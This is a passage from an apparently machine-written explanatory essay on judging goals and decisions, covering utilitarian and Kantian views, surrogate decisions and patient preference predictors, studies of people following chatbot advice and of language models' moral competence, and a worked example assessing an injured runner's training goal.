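Utilitarians instead give everyone's interests equal weight and favour the goal with the best total. Suppose the lake is worth 10 to the dentist, the pool is worth 6, and each household that loses its well is worse off by 3. With four households, the lake's total is 10 − 4 × 3 = −2, so he should use the pool. With one household, the lake's total is 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than the pool's 6, so he should choose the lake even though that household still has no water.

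In the second case, a defender of limits will object that the dentist's pleasure does nothing for the people with the dry well. A utilitarian can reply that the dentist should spend some of his gain on a new well for them, or that everyone would be worse off if people could take each other's water. Defenders of limits face a difficulty too. Few people would insist on the household's consent if a dam were the only way to save a town from a flood, so anyone who believes in limits has to say when they can be overridden. Adding up interests, on the other hand, can demand too much. The money for the lake, or even for a season ticket to the pool, could do far more good for people who have never had clean water.

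A third view is that people ought to have certain goals. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant named two: one's own perfection, which includes developing one's abilities, and the happiness of others. He left out one's own happiness because everyone already wants it, and he thought people could have a duty to adopt a goal only if they might otherwise neglect it. He left out the perfection of others because part of a person's perfection is setting goals by their own judgement, which nobody else can do for them.

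Barbara Herman defends a version of this view in *Obligatory Ends*. She compares the will to a teacher's power to give grades. The standard for grading is merit, and a teacher who grades by whim or for a bribe misuses that power. Herman thinks that acting for reasons also has a standard, so anyone who acts has the end of choosing correctly. Because people easily make mistakes, for example by treating themselves as exceptions, they need to develop abilities that help them choose correctly, such as imagination and self-control, and avoid ways of living that damage those abilities. Their other goals have to be suitable for someone whose end is to choose correctly.

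According to Herman, an open-ended duty to promote some good tends either to take over a person's life or to let her do almost nothing. An obligatory end avoids both problems because it affects which other goals make sense for her, without requiring her to maximise anything. If the dentist had counted his neighbours' happiness among his own ends, he would have asked about the wells before he planned the lake.

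An instrumentalist will deny that acting for reasons commits anyone to more than taking effective means to their goals. Herman recognises that the comparison with teaching is also imperfect, because a teacher can resign but nobody can stop making choices. She concludes that nobody can escape the standard. A critic could answer that the teacher's standard comes from a role people designed for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the will.

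Kant's second end, the happiness of others, raises the question of who decides what would make someone happy when people disagree about it. He thought others should decide for themselves what their happiness consists in, but that we may refuse to help with something we think won't make them happy. That advice is hard to follow when the other person can't say what she wants.

### Deciding for a patient

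Doctors often treat patients who can't choose for themselves. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. These figures come from *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, which also describes the usual order of standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. If the patient wrote an advance directive, doctors should follow it. If she didn't, a surrogate, usually her next of kin, should make the decision she would have made (substituted judgement). If the surrogate knows too little about her preferences to do that, the surrogate should choose whichever option would be best for her (the best interests standard).

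The two standards can conflict. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion to survive. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate should refuse it if the patient would have. The best-interests standard seems to favour the transfusion, but it may not if living by her faith is part of what makes her life go well. So anyone who applies that standard needs a theory of well-being.

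*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that others should make the same decision for them. That claim is much more plausible than "people should do what most people do", because the life at stake is the patient's own. But it can't guide decisions about a newborn, who has never had values. It is also controversial when a person has changed. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should respect a competent person's refusal of treatment even if she later develops dementia and seems content. Rebecca Dresser objected that this could sacrifice the patient who exists now to the opinions of someone who could not foresee what her life would be like.

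Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviewed 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her preferences with them beforehand. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates were more accurate if they had talked to the patient about her wishes.

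High agreement can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients considered whether they would want the drug tPA, which dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. Their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time. But 195 patients wanted the drug, and 195 surrogates predicted that their patient would want it. If the researchers had paired patients and surrogates at random, the proportion that agreed would have been about

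0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951

A statistic called kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

(0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these surrogates showed little knowledge of what their own patients wanted. A stranger who predicted that every patient would want the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time.

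### Predictions from similar people

If a stranger can do that well, perhaps doctors should use statistics instead of asking the family. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she doesn't. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates were right in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

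This rule ignores everything about the patient except her prognosis. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed "patient preference predictor" in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. The predictor might well be more accurate than surrogates, but Shalowitz and colleagues ask which matters more, the decision or who makes it. A patient might prefer her husband to decide, even if he is more likely to get it wrong.

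In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Many of the surrogates also thought that how to make the decision should be up to them rather than determined by the patient's preferences. If patients disagree, surrogates' views won't settle how predictors should be used.

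Critics also object that a prediction from group statistics fails to respect the individual, even if it is correct. Suppose surveys show that 90% of people like a certain patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced dementia. He probably would too, but this prediction doesn't depend on anything he cared about. To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a language model trained further on the patient's own writings and records, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. In a 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they report that other researchers used different methods to build a similar prototype, which was up to 70.6% accurate. Typical surrogates are about as accurate, so the case for replacing them is still unproven.

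Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalisation doesn't solve the problem. If a patient's messages show what he would want, his family and doctors could read them and also see when he wrote them and whether he was joking. If his messages don't show what he would want, the model has to rely on patterns in other people's text. It might connect his taste for horror films and Chinese takeaways with refusing life support, and then state this conclusion in his style. Marchegiani would rather have software find the patient's relevant statements and present them word for word.

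A great advantage of her proposal is that families can check the evidence. But it may be less of an alternative than it seems, because someone still has to draw a conclusion from the statements. A man might write hundreds of messages about his independence without mentioning a ventilator. No single message would settle whether he would want one, but his daughter might learn a good deal from all of them together, and a model might help her interpret them.

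Statistics about other people can also be combined with evidence about the patient. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics, the odds that this patient would want them are 1 to 9. Suppose he once told his daughter that he would want every treatment available, and that a man who would want antibiotics is 20 times as likely to say this as a man who would refuse them. The odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 20 / 29 ≈ 0.69, so the prediction is now that he would want antibiotics.

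Using a statistical prediction of what a patient would want is easiest to reconcile with respect for him if he agreed to it while he could still decide. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a surrogate and a predictor in their advance directives. Without his agreement, a prediction based on similar people is still better than a guess, provided that good evidence about him overrides it and nobody presents it as something he said. It would be disrespectful to ignore what he told his daughter because most men of his age and education would have said something else.

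### Advice that people follow

People who can decide for themselves don't need a surrogate, but other people and now chatbots still influence which goals they take up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this influence with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being before and after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also asked whether participants had followed the advice.

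In the groups that discussed personal problems, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed it slightly more often when the model had access to their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. But immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up there was no detectable difference between them.

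The trial doesn't show that the advice was bad. The control group also had a pleasant conversation and received suggestions, so the trial didn't measure how either group would have felt without a conversation. Two or three weeks is too short to judge a change of career. The trial also relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. The researchers blocked potentially harmful messages, so the results may not apply to a chatbot without that protection.

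The trial shows why an adviser shouldn't treat compliance as success. Someone who counted only how many people followed the advice would have concluded that the personal conversations worked better. However, people are somewhat critical of the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the system gave bad reasons for it.

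### Norms for a role

If neither compliance nor preference shows that advice is good, advisers need another standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor guide to what people value, partly because people sometimes have no settled way to trade one value against another. They propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those norms.

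Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good accountant gives her client accurate advice about his taxes, keeps his affairs private and refuses to help him commit fraud. She doesn't try to satisfy all his desires or decide how he should live. For a chatbot on an eating-disorder helpline, a sensible norm would be never to suggest a weight-loss target, even if the user asks for one. An evaluator could check compliance with this norm without knowing everything the user wanted.

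One objection is that the norms of a role can be bad. The philosopher F. H. Bradley, who thought that much of morality consists in the duties of one's station, admitted in *Ethical Studies* (1876) that a person's community may be in a rotten condition. A loyal overseer on a slave plantation fulfilled his role by doing terrible things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the slaves would never have agreed to such norms. This is a good answer, but it relies mostly on agreement, and what people agree to depends on their preferences and on how much bargaining power they have, which may be unequal. If only agreements made in fair conditions count, we need a moral standard of fairness that doesn't come from the role.

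### Right verdicts and good reasons

An adviser whose goals affect other people should also notice when a moral question arises. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities set out a plan for testing whether AI systems can do this. The UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, explains that they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A boy who returns a lost wallet only because he thinks he is on camera performs well but hasn't shown much competence.

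The researchers give several reasons why a language model's good answers may not show competence. Its training text may have contained the test questions and discussions of the answers. Its answers may also depend on the question's format, and some models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. The researchers recommend unfamiliar questions that vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, whether a man may lie to his wife can depend on whether he is planning a surprise party, but not on whether it is Monday or Tuesday. The researchers also note that moral norms vary between cultures, which better tests can't resolve.

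*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) raises a similar concern, that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic as an analogy. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would not be good at arithmetic, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

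Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, the models and ordinary people responded to 12 moral cases from published research. They had to identify the morally relevant features, say how much each mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and list any further information that would help. Then 590 non-expert judges compared pairs of responses. Four of the six models did better than people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

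The second experiment used 12 new cases. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details to make the important facts harder to spot. This time, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

The differences were modest. The researchers used a statistical model in which a response with a score of *β* beats the human response with probability

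1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, or about 41%. The human responses were better than typical ones because the researchers chose the best of several for each case.

It is also unclear why the models did worse, because the new cases differed from the old ones in two ways. The relevant facts were harder to find, and the models couldn't have seen the cases before. The judges may not have been very good at recognising moral skill, either. In the second experiment, they rated professional philosophers' responses no better than other people's. Philosophers may have no special skill at this, or the judges may have missed it. The experiments give good reason to distrust scores from tidy cases, but weaker evidence about how competent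 these models were.

Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve the problem, because an adviser's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the verdict. It is more revealing to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the dentist consults two advisers, and both tell him not to build the dam. The first has found out who uses the water. The second objects to any plan that contains a word like "take" or "destroy". If the houses below switch to mains water and no longer need their wells, the first adviser should reconsider, but the second will still object. The second will approve the same dam if the dentist calls it "landscaping with seasonal water retention".

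A test made of standard cases might never distinguish these advisers. If the wording matches the harm in 95 of 100 cases, with loaded words in harmful plans and none in harmless ones, the second adviser will be right 95 times. But people rarely describe their own goals so candidly. If the wording matches the harm in only 60 of the next 100 plans, the second adviser will be right 60 times, and many of the mistakes will be approvals of harmful plans with pleasant names.

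## Carrying out an assessment

An evaluator who has settled on her standards still has to apply them to somebody's actual choice. She can do this in eight steps:

1. Say which verdict is at issue (optimal, intelligent or healthy) and for whom.
2. List the available goals, including having no goal.
3. Fix the criteria before finding out what the person chose.
4. Gather evidence about how each goal does on each criterion.
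5. Exclude any goal that fails a minimum requirement.
6. Compare the goals that remain.
7. Test how far the ranking depends on the assumptions.
8. Write down what would change the verdict.

In an invented case, a runner who tore a calf muscle last year has chosen a goal for the next six months, and her physiotherapist wants to know whether she chose well. He asks whether, on the evidence now available, the goal is optimal for her, judged by how much she would value the results. He also asks whether it is healthy, which here mostly means whether it is likely to injure her again. Before asking which goal she picked, he lists her options: a marathon, a 10 km race, a programme of strength training, and no goal at all. He includes the last because the best of three bad goals would still be a bad choice.

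### Listing what matters

The runner may not be able to list everything she wants from her running. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found in *Generating Objectives* that people facing important decisions list only about half of the objectives that matter to them. In three studies, business students wrote down every objective they thought was relevant to a decision. They then ticked the relevant ones on a prepared list of about 30 and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

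| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Already on own list | Recognised only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The missing objectives mattered. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it. They rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of themselves.

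Keeney interviewed 12 executives at a new software company. They agreed that their combined list of 39 specific objectives represented what the company wanted to achieve, but on average each had mentioned only 14.

Some of the gap may come from overlapping items in the prepared lists. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", so a student who had written one could count the other as an omission. But students matched their own objectives to the list generously, which makes the gap look smaller. Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. Forgetting objectives does no harm if they favour the same option as the remembered ones.

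It takes little effort to get a fuller list of objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, gave 295 business students a second chance to add to their lists. Students who were only asked to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who read that people usually miss more than half of their objectives and can find more if they think harder added 2.77. Those who read the same message and were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. The added objectives were about as important to the students as the original ones, though the message had told them to expect that. In another of the experiments, showing people examples at the start worked badly, perhaps because the examples narrowed their thinking. So an evaluator should let people write their own lists, press them for more, and only then show them a prepared list.

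The runner first writes "finish a race" and "don't get hurt again". When the physiotherapist tells her she has probably missed half of what matters, she adds seeing her friends at the running club, being able to lift her small son, and keeping some Sundays free. With these in mind, she values success at 100 for the marathon, 60 for the 10 km race and 30 for strength training. Having no goal counts as 0, and an injury is worth −50. Falling short without an injury is worth 10, because she would still be fitter than with no goal. They also agree that she should not choose a goal with more than a 15% risk of injury.

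### The runner's options

The physiotherapist checks that the runner's beliefs about the goals are true and that each goal would fit her other plans. He then estimates her chances of achieving each one from the records of similar runners and from her own recovery.

| Goal | Success | Injury | Plain failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon | 30% | 40% | 30% | 13 |
| 10 km race | 75% | 10% | 15% | 41.5 |
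| Strength training | 90% | 2% | 8% | 26.8 |
| No goal | – | – | – | 0 |

The marathon's expected value, for example, is

0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10 = 13

The limit on injury risk rules out the marathon. Of the remaining goals, the 10 km race has the highest expected value, so it is the optimal choice.

If 60% of similar runners chose the marathon, these figures would stay the same, because the calculation doesn't include how many people choose a goal. Those runners' injuries do matter, because they are part of the evidence for the 40%.

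The physiotherapist waits until now to ask what she chose. If she says the marathon, he can tell her that it is too risky and scores lower than the other two. But she may still have chosen intelligently. If a doctor had told her that she had a 65% chance of success, a 5% chance of injury and a 30% chance of plain failure, the marathon would have scored 65.5 on her information, and choosing it would have been sensible.

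### Testing the ranking

The marathon would lose even without the ceiling. To tie with the 10 km race, finishing it would have to be worth *V*, where

0.3*V* − 20 + 3 = 41.5

so *V* = 195, nearly twice what the runner said. More optimism about her fitness wouldn't help either. If she finished the marathon every time she avoided injury, it would score 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, which is still less than 41.5.

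The 10 km race also scores well above strength training. The two would be equal if she valued an injury at about −234, or if her chance of finishing the race fell from 75% to about 46% and her chance of failing without injury rose by the same amount.

But a small error in the race's estimated injury risk could change the verdict. If the risk is 16% and the chance of success is 69%, the race still scores 34.9, but its risk exceeds the ceiling, so strength training becomes the better choice. The physiotherapist should therefore spend any extra time on estimating this risk, and does not need to refine the value assigned to a marathon.

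He can then record the verdict and what would change it. If her calf hurts after three easy runs, she should switch to strength training. If another season of recovery cuts the marathon's injury risk to 15% and raises her chance of finishing to 55%, the marathon will score 50.5 and become the best choice. This note also makes it harder for him to claim later that he expected the outcome.

### When standards conflict

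The physiotherapist gave injury a weight of −50 and also set an upper limit on it. These are different ways of handling a conflict between standards, and each has some merit.

With weights, a large gain by one standard can make up for a small loss by another. Most people treat price and quality this way, and the method uses all the evidence. But it also means that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. If finishing a marathon were worth 200 to the runner, the weights would favour a goal with a 40% chance of another torn muscle. She may also not know whether an injury would be half as bad as finishing a marathon would be good.

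A minimum requirement, like a satisficer's threshold, needs less information. It suits harms that are hard to reverse, and harms to other people who won't share in the reward. One objection to a ceiling on injury risk is that it counts injury twice. If the value of −50 covers everything bad about an injury, the ceiling can only exclude goals that would have been worth the risk. The best reply is that nobody can be sure the −50 is right. The ceiling is also arbitrary near the line, since a goal with a 15% risk passes and one with 16% fails, whatever else they offer. A ceiling that is too strict can exclude every goal. With a ceiling of 1%, the runner would have no goal, although strength training is worth 26.8 to her.

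Under a fixed priority, the evaluator ranks goals by the most important standard and uses the next one only to break ties. This makes sense if no amount of one thing could make up for the loss of another, as some people believe is true of rights. It prevents many small conveniences from adding up to outweigh something vital. It works badly for the runner, because if avoiding a running injury comes first, having no goal beats every other option and nothing else she cares about affects the choice.

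Ignoring small differences in risk can produce a circular ranking of goals. Suppose the more rewarding goal wins when two risks are within ten percentage points of each other, and the less risky goal wins otherwise. Three goals have risks of 0%, 8% and 16%, and the riskier ones are more rewarding. The 8% goal beats the 0% goal and the 16% goal beats the 8% goal, but the 0% goal beats the 16% goal. For most personal goals, it is probably better to set a few minimum requirements for serious harm and weigh everything else.

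### Goals that resist precise ranking

Sometimes nobody can supply the weights. Suppose the runner could spend her training evenings in a choir instead. She thinks it over carefully, and neither the choir nor the 10 km race seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the organisers waive her £20 entry fee, the race improves slightly and still doesn't seem better than the choir.

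Raz regards cases like this as a sign that the options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. One of her arguments relies on small improvements. A dreadful choir is plainly worse than the race, and it could be improved a little at a time until it became the good choir. No single small improvement seems enough to make two comparable things incomparable, so the good choir must be comparable with the race too.

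Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument by small steps relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap. The objection is serious, but it leaves open how to explain the waived fee, which Chang attributes to parity and others attribute to incomparability or vagueness.

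The dispute affects what an evaluator can say about the choice. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) suggests that there may be no justified choice between options that can't be compared, whereas it is roughly right that a person may rationally choose either of two options that are on a par. If the runner joins the choir, an evaluator who accepts parity can say that no available goal was better, but shouldn't call the choir optimal, because that would mean it was at least as good as the race.

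Goals can sometimes be ranked even when their values are imprecise. Suppose the runner can only say that success is worth between 80 and 150 for the marathon, 50 and 70 for the 10 km race, and 25 and 35 for strength training. The expected values are then 7 to 28 for the marathon, 34 to 49 for the 10 km race, and 22.3 to 31.3 for strength training. The 10 km race's lowest value is above the highest value of either alternative, so it ranks first, and the runner doesn't need more precise numbers.

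Joshua Gert proposed using ranges like these to represent hard comparisons in general, but Chang argues that they can't capture parity. Ranges that don't overlap can confirm a ranking, but an overlap doesn't show that neither option is better. For example, the race with free entry and the same race with a £20 fee would have overlapping ranges, yet the free one is obviously better.

Parity also causes a problem for the rule of preferring a plan that is better for one person and not worse for anybody else. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that this rule leads to circular preferences if options can be on a par. Suppose the runner and her husband each need a hobby, and that for both of them choir and racing are on a par, even if one comes with a small extra.

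| Plan | Runner | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| A | Choir with free lunch | Choir |
| B | Choir | Race with free entry |
| C | Race with free entry | Race |
| D | Race | Choir with free lunch |

Plan A is better than B for the runner and not worse for her husband. B beats C in the same way because of his free entry, C beats D because of hers, and D beats A because of his free lunch. To avoid this circle, the rule must require a plan to be at least as good for everyone else, and a plan that is merely on a par doesn't meet that condition. An evaluator needs to take the same care when comparing goals by several standards instead of for several people.

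### Criteria fitted to the choice

An admiring friend may say that ambition is what counts if the runner picks the marathon, but might have praised her patience if she had picked strength training. Criteria that change with the choice in this way are a sign that the evaluator has fitted them to it. To catch this error, evaluators can compare their reasons with criteria they wrote down beforehand, or ask a colleague who doesn't know what the runner picked to assess the options.

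Criteria can also change for good reasons, because people forget many of their objectives. The runner may explain that she wants to raise money for the hospice that looked after her father. This is a real objective that she forgot to list, so the physiotherapist should add it and apply it to every goal. If she could raise as much by running 10 km, the new criterion gives the marathon no advantage.

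### Standards taken from the choices they judge

A standard can also match people's choices because the evaluator derived it from them. Suppose the physiotherapist sees that 60% of similar runners choose the marathon and infers that finishing one must be worth 200 to them. The marathon then scores 0.3 × 200 − 17 = 43, the highest of the three, and he concludes that most runners choose optimally.

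He could have said this whatever they chose. If 60% had picked strength training, he could have raised its value from 30 to 50, giving it the top score of 44.8. The sign of this error is that no choices could have counted against the people who made them.

Even if values fitted to one hundred runners correctly predict what the next hundred choose, the runners may be choosing badly. So the physiotherapist needs evidence that doesn't come from the choices, such as how many runners were injured and how much finishing meant to them a year later. Someone who scores an agent's goals with a model of human choices needs independent evidence for the same reason.

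### Judging a decision by its luck

Suppose the runner chooses the 10 km race and tears her calf again. The injury does not by itself mean that she chose badly, because the assessment had already counted a 10% chance of injury against the race. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In the first of their five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information both times.

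The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included, so Baron and Hershey also used bets with known odds, in which a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Luck affected their ratings even when he took the $200, a choice they rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

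Another experiment shows that this bias can lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. Participants said how willing they were to let another student choose between two decks of cards for them, with a red card winning money. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to one that was half red. Switching was a poor decision after a red card, which was evidence that the unknown deck had plenty of reds, but sensible after a black one. Yet when the student had switched after a red card and won twice, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose and one became less willing. When the student had switched after a black card and lost twice, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

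Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so part of this difference may reflect what they mean by a good decision. But the 44 who thought it shouldn't count showed the same bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. People who read about a success were also more inclined to think that most people would have chosen the operation, so luck may affect which choices seem normal as well as which seem good.

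To check for this error, an evaluator can ask whether her verdict would change if only the luck changed. She can also ask a colleague to judge the decision without knowing how it turned out.

Outcomes are still useful evidence in some situations. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a reason to suspect a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Results from a series of similar decisions can also help correct the estimates. One torn muscle is weak evidence against a risk of 10%. But if eight of the next 20 similar runners injure themselves while training for a 10 km race, the physiotherapist should revise his estimate, because a 10% risk would produce eight or more injuries less than once in a thousand times. He should give the next runner different advice, though the first runner's choice was still good on the evidence she had.
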